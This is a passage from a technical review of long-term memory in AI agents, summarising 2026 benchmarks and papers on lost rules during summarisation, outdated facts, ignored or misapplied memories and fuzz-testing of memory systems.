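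The proposed remedy is to keep rules in a separate block, which the software never summarises and restores after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests, while the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. It works for rules that the software can recognise and quote. "I'm allergic to peanuts" is not phrased as an instruction, so a system could easily leave it out of the protected block, although it should apply to every dinner order.

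### Errors that return after deletion

An agent's memory can affect the evidence from which it later writes new memories. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call one result of this "error reproduction". For example, an agent might store the false rule that it must search every cupboard before using the microwave. It follows the rule on its next task and succeeds despite the unnecessary searching, so the record of that task shows a success that began with a search of the cupboards. When the agent later draws lessons from its records, it can derive the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

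The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of what the agent did and whether it succeeded, but no rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar past attempts and either reads them directly or uses them to write advice, which can be actions to imitate, a general strategy or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks. The agent discards the advice after the task.

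Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on simulated housework, online shopping and school science. Each agent had ten rounds of practice with 50 tasks per round, and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The average success rates were:

| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Past attempts, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Past attempts only | 53.5% |
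| Past attempts and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

The selector may account for some of Anti-Persistence's advantage. A closer comparison kept the temporary advice and changed only whether the agent stored it afterwards. Discarding the advice gave better results in all four cases. The gain was 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on housework but only 3 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already succeeded more than 90% of the time.

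There is less evidence that the loop itself causes the harm. Rules derived from attempts that used a suspect rule were up to 55 percentage points more likely to be suspect themselves. But a rule counted as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often, which could happen because those tasks were harder. Anti-Persistence also leaves part of the loop in place, because temporary advice still shapes the attempts that the agent stores.

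An agent that discards all its rules loses the benefit of the correct ones. In a small test with 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones.

### The chance of surviving 50 rewrites

If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability p, the chance that the detail survives n rewrites is

S(n) = pⁿ

For p = 0.98 and n = 50, this is about 0.36. A process that loses one detail in 50 in each rewrite would therefore lose nearly two-thirds of the details after 50 rewrites, or about seven weeks if it runs nightly.

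The calculation assumes that p is the same for every detail and every rewrite, that losses are independent, and that each rewrite starts from the previous version, so a lost detail never returns. In practice, some details are more likely to survive than others. If half of them always survived and the other half survived each rewrite with probability 0.96, the average survival rate for the first rewrite would still be 0.98, but about 56% of the details would remain after 50 rewrites. A user may also mention a lost detail again, which gives the system another chance to record it.

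The first write often loses the most information because it condenses pages of conversation into a few sentences, whereas a later rewrite may copy most entries unchanged. In HaluMem, Mem0 failed to store 57% of the expected facts on the first write, so later rewrites could lose at most the remaining 43%. Mem0 did better on important facts, scoring 65% when facts were weighted by importance.

Later losses can still be large when a system must shorten its text each time. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 project rules into a long conversation and summarised it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules remained after the first round, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. The second and third rounds thus kept only about 68% and 74% of the rules that were left, far below 98%. The model kept working confidently and broke the rules it had lost. In a separate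 test, a single summary about one thirty-seventh of the original length lost 60% of 2,000 facts about drugs. In that test, the model said it didn't have the missing information and invented nothing, so a user would have noticed the gap. Zahn and Chana propose their own storage method, which these results favour.

For lessons learned from tasks, rewriting did more damage than the first write. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles and solutions in the same order and changed only how it could update its memory:

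| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but did not edit them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original attempts and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

An agent that writes each lesson without seeing earlier ones can lose information only at the first write. Such an agent scored 6.6 points lower than one that kept the original attempts. Letting the agent see and rewrite earlier lessons lowered the score by another 26.8 points. Much of this second drop occurred even when the agent could not edit anything, probably because flawed lessons influenced the new ones. It is unclear how far this applies to facts about a user, which need less interpretation than lessons do.

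### Rewriting with the original record underneath

Despite these losses, there are good reasons to rewrite memories. Reading everything is expensive. Zahn and Chana calculate that answering a question costs $0.57 if the model has to read 7,000 facts, and $0.002 if the software looks up the right one. Rewriting can also bring together information scattered across conversations. Garg and colleagues tested a simple system that stores every conversation word for word. It cannot make summary errors, and it did best on facts with conditions. It was weakest on coexisting preferences and chains of facts, where nothing in its store connected the separate conversations.

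Removing old material also helps. In the experiment with GPT-5.4, agents that could delete lessons scored 14 points higher than those that could only add them. Zhang and colleagues also accept that an agent cannot accumulate raw records indefinitely and will eventually need some form of summary.

A system can use a summary as a guide to the original record and rewrite it each time from the original conversations instead of the last summary. In the survival calculation, the chance that a detail is in the current version then stays at 98%, however many versions came before, and a detail that one version missed can return in the next. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model still solved all 19 after 50 rounds when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, but solved only ten by the tenth round when it updated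 the lessons after each puzzle.

Rereading everything becomes slower as the history grows, so a product might do it only occasionally or only for entries that matter. Helwig uses a less demanding version for a software project. The agent adds to a log at every decision and never rewrites it, because summaries tended to keep the plan but lose the reasons for it. The original record has to be complete enough to settle a doubt, and it has to show who was speaking. A transcript contains the assistant's mistake about Mark, but it also shows that the user never mentioned him.

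## Memories that have gone out of date

A memory that was stored correctly can become false when the user's life changes. The system then has to recognise that newer information affects the memory and keep the old version from influencing its answers. OpenAI's scores on time-sensitive prompts suggest that this is still difficult.

### Why similarity search returns old facts

Similarity search does not rank addresses by date. The question "Where does the user live?" names no city, so it matches "I live in Leeds" and "I live in York" about equally well, and tiny differences between the vectors determine which comes first. If the newer message was "We finally got the keys to the flat in York", the Leeds sentence may match better because it shares the word "live" with the question. A better embedding model would not reliably help, since both sentences are about where the user lives.

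Some changes are also much less obvious than others. Suppose the user said in March that they went to a gym in Leeds every morning before work, and the agent inferred and stored "Avoid calls before nine". If the user later writes "I've moved from Leeds to York", the message explicitly replaces the address. It also implies that the gym habit has ended, which removes the agent's reason for avoiding early calls. A system can find the old address by searching for records of where the user lives, but to find the records about the gym and the calls, it has to work out that they depended on living in Leeds.

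### Real facts that changed

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often search returns an outdated fact when the replacement is explicit. It uses 892 Wikidata facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a politician's office. A program turns each version of a fact into a sentence and gives the sentences to the memory system in chronological order, with the year attached as a label but not included in the text. The questions are about the current version, such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" Murshed used 424 facts to tune the systems and the other 468 to test them.

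When the system kept every sentence and searched by similarity, an outdated version of the fact came first for 53% of the questions. Most of the facts had only two versions, so the search did about as well as choosing at random.

Murshed describes search results with two measures. Current@1 is the share of questions for which the first result is the current version of the right fact. Contamination@5 is the share for which the first five results contain both the current version and an outdated one. A low contamination score is good only if the current version is among the first five, because a system that fails to return it also scores zero.

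The simplest repair is to take the two most similar results and put the newer one first, which raises current@1 from 46.4% to 92.5%. It works much less well for facts that changed often, because the current version may not be among those two results. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, current@1 was only 53.3%. In a personal assistant, people who move house or change jobs most often would benefit least.

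Ranking by date also leaves the old versions in the results, and contamination@5 stays at 97.4%. To find out whether this matters, Murshed gave the top five results to two answering models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6. Neither is a current model. The accuracy of their answers was:

| What the system does | Current@1 | Contamination@5 | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, with dates | GLM, with dates |
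|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Also ranks the top two by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Finds records by name, newest first, and keeps old versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Finds records by name, newest first, and overwrites old versions | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

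The last two rows are a controlled comparison. For the question about Sagan, both policies look up the name and put the newest record first, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The policy that keeps old versions also returns "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe", which the other policy has already overwritten. On each of the 468 questions, both policies returned the same sentence first, so their current@1 scores are identical. Qwen's accuracy still differed by 65.6 percentage points between the policies and GLM's by 29.5, which only the other four results can explain.

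Without dates, a model that reads both sentences about Sagan has no sound way to choose between them. Qwen seems to have relied on their order. Ranking by date put the current sentence first and scored 22.9 points worse than plain similarity search. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, it scored 13.9 points better than similarity search. Qwen probably treated the last sentence as the latest, as it would be in a story or a chat log.

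Once Murshed included the year with each sentence, the gap between the two policies disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving the answering model the date of each record. This is difficult with some products, such as Mem0, which according to Murshed does not return a date showing when each memory was valid.

### Recognising two versions of the same fact

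A system has to recognise that two sentences describe the same fact before it can overwrite one with the other. This looks easy in the table because the 468 test facts concern 467 different subjects, so a matching name almost always means a matching fact. In a personal assistant's store, most records are about one person, so a rule that overwrote any record with a matching name could replace the user's allergy with their new address.

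Names also vary, so Murshed repeated the test with later sentences that used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Current@1 fell from 97.2% to 16.9% for a system that overwrote records when the full name matched. It fell from 85.9% to 51.3% for one that overwrote sentences that were similar enough, which is closer to what many products do. When GLM-4.6 decided what to overwrite, current@1 was 45.9%, mostly because the model failed to link sentences that belonged together. Conversation is harder still, since a user may refer to the same person as "Anna", "my sister" and "she".

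A smaller test with 150 facts included commercial and open-source memory software. Graphiti, Zep's open-source graph software, detected 157 of 179 replacements and marked the old facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. The current fact came first for only 34.7% of questions. When Murshed made the search put valid facts first, the figure rose to 83.3%. An older version of Mem0, which could update memories, led to 72.0% correct answers. A newer version, which only adds memories, led to 62.7%, a drop consistent with the design change.

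### When old memories are worse than none

An agent that acts on a stale memory may do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated agent that chooses a tool for each task. The agent can see the type of task but has to learn from experience which tool works. Each run has four phases of 40 tasks. The right tools stay the same in the first phase, change a little in the second, reverse in the third and go back in the fourth.

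Over 50 runs, the success rate during the reversal was 30.9% with no memory and 21.0% with append-only memory, which keeps every record active. The agent with memory kept choosing the tools that used to work. Replacing an old record with the latest success also gave 21.0%, because the old record led the agent to the wrong tool and the agent rarely had a new success to replace it with.

The system that Zhou and colleagues propose, also called TEPA, succeeded 95.0% of the time. It stores each lesson under a key, here the type of task, and counts the outcomes that support or contradict it. It retires a lesson whose recent success rate is below 34% after at least three outcomes, or whose estimated overall success rate is below 30% after at least five. Retired lessons go into an archive, where they no longer affect the agent. The failures, about two in the 40 tasks, came mostly just after the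 reversal, before enough contrary evidence had built up.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good:

ξ × η > b

Here ξ is the probability that the search returns a stale record, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit from records that are still correct. If the search returns a stale record for half of all tasks and the agent follows it 60% of the time, stale records cause a loss of 30 percentage points. Memory is worth having only if the correct records add more than that.

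The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often. It contains no language model, the researchers chose when and how completely the tools would reverse, and the software could always identify which records concerned the same type of task. When the researchers gave TEPA wrong keys 20% of the time, its success rate fell to 77.7%. Over all four phases, TEPA's lead over append-only memory was 17 points, compared with 74 during the reversal. A version with real files gave almost the same results, but it used the same schedule of changes.

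In another simulation, user preferences reversed. After the reversal, agents with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, while agents with no memory succeeded 83.7% of the time. Over the whole simulation, the best version of TEPA prevented the damage from outdated memories but did no better than having no memory.

### Changed facts in long histories

For MemoryAgentBench's test of selective forgetting, Hu and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of short facts into one history. The facts have serial numbers, and the instructions tell the agent that a higher number means a newer fact. Some questions need one fact, such as the country where a tool was created. Others need a chain of facts, such as the place where somebody's spouse died. With histories of 262,000 tokens, the results were:

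| System | One fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, reading the full history | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the latest 128,000 tokens | 45% | 5% |
| Keyword search with GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 3% |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 2% |
| Zep with GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 3% |

No system got more than 28% of the chain questions right. Mem0 and Zep did much worse than the same model without them, even though that model could read only about half of the history. The questions are reasonable, since OpenAI's o4-mini answered all the single-fact questions and 80% of the chain questions correctly when the history was 6,000 tokens long. At 32,000 tokens, it got 61% and 14% right. These are 2025 systems, and newer models should do better, but the test also helped the agents by numbering the statements, which users don't do.

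For single facts in a short history, replacing the old value with the new one is enough. On the 6,000-token version, Zhou and colleagues got 89.0% both with TEPA and with a rule that keeps only the latest value, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. TEPA lost this advantage on the longest history, where it got no questions right and append-only memory got 35%. A system that tracks which facts are current may still fail to find the one it needs.

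### Months of changes

*MemoryAgentBench* changes most facts only once. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Memora benchmark, which simulates people whose preferences, activities and goals change repeatedly. It has ten invented users and 600 questions. Over a simulated quarter, each user has about 2,000 sessions, or about 22 a day, and the memory system has to handle about 1,170 additions, updates and deletions.

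Most benchmarks give credit when the right information appears in an answer, even if outdated information appears beside it. Memora also checks for information that should be absent. Its score for each question is

FAMA = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

P is the share of required items that appear in the answer, A is the share of outdated items that the answer correctly leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of items. Suppose a film recommendation should reflect four current preferences and ignore two outdated ones. An answer that reflects all four but also one of the outdated ones has P = 1, A = 0.5 and λ = 2/6, so it scores 0.83. The penalty is mild, even though the outdated preference could decide which film the user gets.

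Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. On questions about remembered facts, every system's score fell as the history grew from a week to three months. A-Mem fell from 71.8 to 40.8 out of 100, Mem0 from 40.4 to 19.9 and MemoBase from 43.6 to 15.2. Averaged over the six systems, the penalty for outdated information rose from about 12% of the credit for correct information after a week to 29% after three months.

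For models that read the conversations directly, the penalty instead shrank as the histories got longer. This happened because the longer histories no longer fitted in their context windows, not because the models had become better at discarding old facts. Many of the old facts, and many of the current ones, never reached the models.

The penalty can change which system looks best. After a month, MemoryOS and A-Mem had more correct information in their answers than Nemori, but Nemori scored higher than both because it used less outdated information. The researchers also examined 25 bad recommendations by hand and traced 16 to preferences that the system should have dropped. In one, the agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, an error the user could easily mistake for an ordinary poor suggestion.

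### Changes that nobody states

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a user implies a change but never announces it. In half of them, the old and new messages concern the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as when someone who cycles to work every day later says they have broken a leg. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then hid the conversations containing the old and new messages among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

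Each scenario has three questions. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The second contains a false premise: "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third is an ordinary request for a commuting plan for this week.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
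| GPT-5.4, reading the history | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing models. It usually identified a change when asked about it directly, but its answers mostly relied on the old fact when the question assumed it. It answered 69% of the direct questions correctly when the change concerned a different part of the user's life, compared with 92% when both messages concerned the same fact.

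Chao and colleagues traced part of LightMem's difficulty to the write stage. When the new message arrived, the system found the matching old record in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those records as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in the store as if equally valid.

CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. When new information arrives, it uses a model to keep each affected record, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. It also checks for effects on other parts of the user's life, such as how an injury changes their commute. CUPMem did far better than the other systems on false premises, but worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are the closest to everyday use.

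Some of the benchmark's right answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot and complains of relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues count this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A careful agent might keep the old address until it could ask. This ambiguity affects the exact scores more than the main finding, because the example of the broken leg doesn't have the same problem.

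### Conclusions drawn from old facts

An agent may update an address and still use a conclusion it drew from the old one. *MEME* tested six memory systems on 100 simulated histories. When the answer depended on another fact that had changed, the systems were right 2.9% of the time on average. When the change meant the answer could no longer be known, they recognised this 1.4% of the time. They were adequate at finding facts that had not changed. Better prompts and most stronger models did not close the gap, but a file-based agent with Claude Opus 4.7 partly closed it.

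One remedy is to store links between each record and the conclusions that depend on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that does this. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the Sydney record as superseded and follows its links to related records, such as restaurant suggestions. It keeps every record, but marks a claim that relied on the old address as needing verification and a past decision based on that claim as historical only.

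In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the advantage came from a separate check for false premises in the question. Without that check, accuracy fell to 83%. Turning off the step that follows links increased wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, and the answering model could see up to five records at once, so it could often work out the consequences without the links.

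The researchers also supplied the links between old records. A deployed system would have to create those links from conversation, and this test does not measure how well it can do that.

Links from memories to their sources also help only if something checks them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studied agents that could inspect the sources of only some of their memories. The agents often relied on an old restriction whose source record had since been withdrawn, even though the link that would have revealed this was available.

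### What each remedy costs

Overwriting old memories keeps the store small, so the answering model has no contradictions to resolve. In Murshed's main test, it reduced the store from 995 sentences to 467. But it also deletes the information needed to answer questions about the past. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which a model rewrote old memories in place, and that system answered 42% of historical questions correctly. PACMI, which kept the old records, answered all of them correctly.

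A system that overwrites also has to determine which information is newer, and the last message it receives may not contain the most recent information. For example, an agent might read an email with a user's old address after the user has mentioned the new one. Murshed simulated this by delivering an old version last for 10% of the facts, and current@1 fell from 97.2% to 87.5%. Contamination@5 stayed at zero because the store held only the outdated version of each affected fact. Comparing dates before overwriting prevented the error, as long as the dates were right.

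Overwriting can delete facts that are still true. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, 98% of answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen model, the method deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention. For 13.3% of the test facts, no version remained among the search results.

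Marking old records as invalid avoids most of this damage. In Murshed's tests, with accurate matching, it gave the same current@1 as overwriting, and wrong decisions were reversible. It took about twice as much storage, which is still little for short text. The method fails if the search ignores the marks, as Graphiti's did. Poor matching also causes errors, because a true record wrongly marked invalid can disappear from search results almost as completely as a deleted one.

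Dated records take even less work, because the answering model resolves the conflict. But they need the right date. If an agent reads a 2023 email in 2026, "stored in 2026" is misleading unless the record also includes the date the email was written. When Murshed shuffled the dates, the score for ranking by date fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, about as bad as plain similarity search. A date on the gym habit would show that the record is old, but not that the user has moved away.

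Only a method that looks for dependencies can deal with the gym habit directly, and this is the most expensive option. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared costs on the half of STALE where a change affects another part of the user's life. They adapted the scenarios so that an agent left a team and later returned:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Three cheaper methods | 30–33% | about 217,000 |
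| TRACE, which checks memories when the agent returns | 58.9% | about 500,000 |
| CUPMem, which checks them whenever new information arrives | 80.6% | about 2 million |

TRACE is the researchers' own system. On Memora, where the changes are explicit, it had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. The extra checking therefore seems worthwhile mainly when a change, such as a move, an injury or a separation, is likely to have unstated consequences.

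On this evidence, the best default for a personal agent is to keep the old record, mark it as superseded, and show its date whenever the agent reads it. The system still has to delete a record when the user asks it to forget something. In other cases, wrongly deleting a record is often worse than wrongly keeping it. If an agent keeps a peanut allergy on file after the user has outgrown it, the user misses out on food they could safely eat. If it deletes the allergy because a later message seemed to replace it, the next dinner order may contain peanuts, and the agent will have no record of the allergy to warn it.

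## Correct memories that are ignored or misapplied

An agent can fail a task even when every record in its memory is accurate and current. It may never look for the record it needs, or it may retrieve the record and ignore it. It may also apply a record to a situation the record doesn't fit, for example by leaving peanuts out of a gift basket for someone else because the user is allergic to them.

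### Facts the agent never looks for

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 tasks in which a stored fact should change the answer to a request that seems unrelated. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the stored fact nor the request mentions almonds, so a search for similar text has nothing to match.

The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long history and later asked about it directly and indirectly. With GPT-5-mini answering, six memory systems got 76–100% of the direct questions right but only 3–14% of the indirect ones. The fact reached the model for at most 12% of the indirect questions. When they put the fact next to the indirect question, GPT-5-mini got 84% right, so it usually had the knowledge to make the connection.

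These figures are for deliberately hard cases. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request were too similar, and in many everyday requests that similarity would make the fact easier for a search to find. The gap still matters to users who test their agents, because a correct answer to "What am I allergic to?" is poor evidence that the agent will remember the allergy when it orders dinner.

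Keeping a user profile permanently in the context window raised the score on indirect questions to 69%, but the system then has to choose in advance what to include. An allergy is an obvious choice, but owning a cat is not, even though it matters if the user later wants lilies, many of which are toxic to cats.

### Facts the agent has but does not use

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents act on what they remember. In one customer-support task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to process it yet. The customer later requests the refund without repeating the amount, and a program checks whether the agent made the right payment. In the hardest version, the amount changes in a later session before that request. Other tasks involve IT operations and a personal assistant. An automatic check confirms that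 the agent can't find the missing fact without memory.

The researchers built five memory designs instead of testing commercial products. One replays all past transcripts, one searches them by similarity, one rewrites a summary after each session, and one stores facts and overwrites old values. The fifth combines the fact store with similarity search.

The widely quoted ignore rates come from a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini. They give the share of tasks in which the agent had the correct information but didn't use it in its actions. On tasks where a fact had changed, the agent with similarity search ignored the correct value in 25 of 55 cases (0.45). An earlier round with a simpler keyword search gave 0.53. With so few cases, the margin of error is at least 13 percentage points either way. The rates are probably also somewhat too high, because the scoring program missed some cases where the agent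 used a value in a different format.

As in StaleBench, the search often returned undated old and new values together, which explains only some of the ignored facts. Agents that had the full transcripts still failed to use all the facts they needed in up to half of the tasks that required several.

The main experiment used three models. On tasks with a changed fact, the average success rates were as follows, with the lowest of the three subject areas in brackets:

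| Memory design | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 48% (37%) | 58% (45%) | 72% (30%) |
| Rewritten summary | 93% (80%) | 97% (90%) | 100% (100%) |
| Fact store that overwrites | 91% (90%) | 97% (90%) | 90% (70%) |
| Full transcripts | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

Many of the failures with similarity search looked like poor reasoning, but designs that keep only the latest value prevented them.

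Mishra and Mishra also added false records to the customer-support memories, again only in the pilot. When 30% of the records were stale, the combined design's success rate fell by 25 points. The fact store's fell by 20 points, but that drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance.

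The pilot compared memory designs by the number of additional successes per extra dollar spent on memory. The fact store did best in customer support, with about 4,800, and in the personal-assistant tasks, with about 3,200. Similarity search did best in IT operations, with about 6,600. Replaying full transcripts produced only 1,200 to 1,700. Every design cost a fraction of a cent per session, so a company would usually lose far more from one wrong refund than it could save by choosing a cheaper design.

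An agent sometimes has a good reason not to act on a memory. In a small additional test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full transcripts but completed only 75% of the refund tasks. In the rest, it quoted the right amount but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was what the customer had said. The program marked these tasks as failures, but many companies would prefer that an agent ask for approval in such cases.

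*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs in which coding agents with memory tried to fix software bugs. Their success rates were within 0.4 points of those of agents without memory. An LLM judge read each run and found that most of the retrieved records were irrelevant. Agents left 51–80% of the relevant records unused, depending on the memory system. Some of these unused records repeated information the agent could already see, so ignoring them did no harm.

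### When one decision depends on another

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with 701 tasks that continue over several sessions. In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six products one at a time, and each must be compatible with earlier purchases. In the travel tasks, people join a group trip one by one with requests that refer to other travellers' plans. The remaining tasks involve web searches and chains of mathematics or physics problems.

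He and colleagues describe the agents they tested as close to the maximum on benchmarks such as LoCoMo. On their own tasks, the share that agents completed was:

| Agent | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with full history | 12% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini with Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
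| GPT-5-mini with similarity search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |

The first model appears as GPT-5-mini in the paper's text and as GPT-5.1-mini in its tables. Repeating the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave somewhat better results, but the agent still completed no travel tasks and at most 13% of the shopping tasks.

Mem0 advertises 92.5% on LoCoMo, possibly for a different version, but the agent using it here completed no shopping tasks. Much of that contrast comes from the scoring, which counts a task as complete only if all six purchases are correct. The agent made 45% of the individual purchases correctly. If errors were independent, it would get all six right less than 1% of the time.

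The tasks are also difficult for reasons other than memory. He et al. gave an agent the correct results of all earlier steps, along with short notes on how to reach them. Its success rate rose from 26% to 42% in maths, from 6% to 11% in web search, from 0% to 5% in travel and from 1% to about 3% in shopping. Better memory would help, but most of the failures would remain. Newer memory methods have made limited progress on the hardest tasks. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) reports best results of 8.7% for shopping and 4.8% for travel.

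A good memory system can help a model by leaving out some of the history. In one travel example, a user wants a breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's lunch two days into the trip, which cost $48. An agent given about 20,000 characters of history chose a $19 restaurant, although the text included Rebecca's lunch. An agent given a 3,000-character extract that included the price chose a $45 restaurant.

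*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the problem is retrieval. Its 400 tasks give an agent a request such as "book that flight" and require it to fill in the details from past conversations. The paper tested seven memory systems with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's supplied details that were right with the share of the required details that it supplied. With the largest model, the systems scored between 22 and 36 out of 100.

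In a separate comparison, F1 was 10.0 without retrieval, 30.7 with the best search method and 53.8 when the researchers supplied exactly the right memories. Better retrieval could add 23 points, but an agent with perfect retrieval would still make many mistakes. Agents often invented a value that the user had never specified instead of keeping the tool's default. With the stronger memory systems, fewer errors came from missing memories and more from memories that the agent had retrieved but not used. Current models would probably score higher.

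### Facts applied where they do not belong

Personal information can also distort answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun misreported a figure from *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) as showing that AI models given users' personal information were on average 10.5 percentage points less accurate on facts.

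Sun and colleagues simulated students learning from a chatbot, with two small Llama models as the students and larger Llama and Qwen models as the teachers. They chose 100 factual questions that the students couldn't answer alone, and each student discussed a question with a teacher before answering it. Students did an average of 10.5% worse when their teachers had access to a user's history. This figure measures the loss in what the students learned, not the drop in the teachers' own accuracy.

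The paper measures the chatbots' accuracy separately, on 500 factual questions paired with user histories. Three models with four methods of personalisation got between 9% and 40% right. When the researchers detected a harmful influence and removed the history's effect from the model's internal calculations, most scores rose to between 75% and 86%. Accuracy fell as the researchers included more of the history. The models were small and the benchmark was designed to expose the problem, so the percentages are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would perform. But they show that an accurate record about a user can lead a model to get facts about the world wrong.

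This complicates the remedy of keeping a permanent profile visible to the agent. A profile makes the agent more likely to notice an allergy when it matters, but it also shows the agent personal facts when a question doesn't need them. Li and colleagues' test rewards an agent for using a fact and has no tasks where the agent should ignore it. *MemCalib* (2026) is a better way to judge such a profile because it scores both overuse and underuse of individual memories.

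Coding agents misapply memories too. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) includes 76 programming tasks that an agent solved on all three attempts without memory. When agents with five different memory systems attempted these tasks, the researchers found 115 failed runs in which a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. The agents tended to copy an old solution without checking whether it fitted the new task. Harmful use of memory seems to have been much rarer in the runs that Xu and colleagues studied, where the judge found it in only 16 of 8,000 runs, five of which succeeded anyway.

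### Searching for failures automatically

A fixed set of questions covers few of the ways users phrase requests and change their plans. Fuzzing, a software testing method, runs a program on many slightly altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies fuzzing to agent memory with a tool called U-Fuzz.

U-Fuzz starts with a question and a copy of the memory store, and changes one of them at a time. It can rephrase the question, ask about a different stored fact, or ask about something the store doesn't contain. It can also keep the question and update or delete the relevant fact, or change an unrelated one. For example, the answer to "Where does Emma live?" should change when U-Fuzz updates "Emma lives in Chicago" to "Emma now lives in Seattle", but not when it adds that Bob likes skiing.

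The tool checks that each change is valid before running the test. It works out the expected answer and supporting evidence from the original conversations and the change it made, then compares them with the answer the system gives and the evidence it retrieves. It uses changes that produce new retrieval patterns as starting points for further tests, whether or not the original test failed.

In 8,000 runs per system on LoCoMo, the average number of distinct failures was:

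| Memory system | U-Fuzz | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 45.3 | 27.7 |
| A-Mem | 73.3 | 35.7 |
| Graphiti | 62.0 | 30.3 |
| MemOS | 53.7 | 30.0 |

The other methods included making random changes and asking a language model to predict which changes would cause a failure. U-Fuzz found 1.6 to 2.1 times as many failures as the best of these on LoCoMo, and 1.5 to 1.7 times as many on LongMemEval-S. It also found more failures than two simpler methods did when it had access only to the agent's final answers, as is usual with commercial products.

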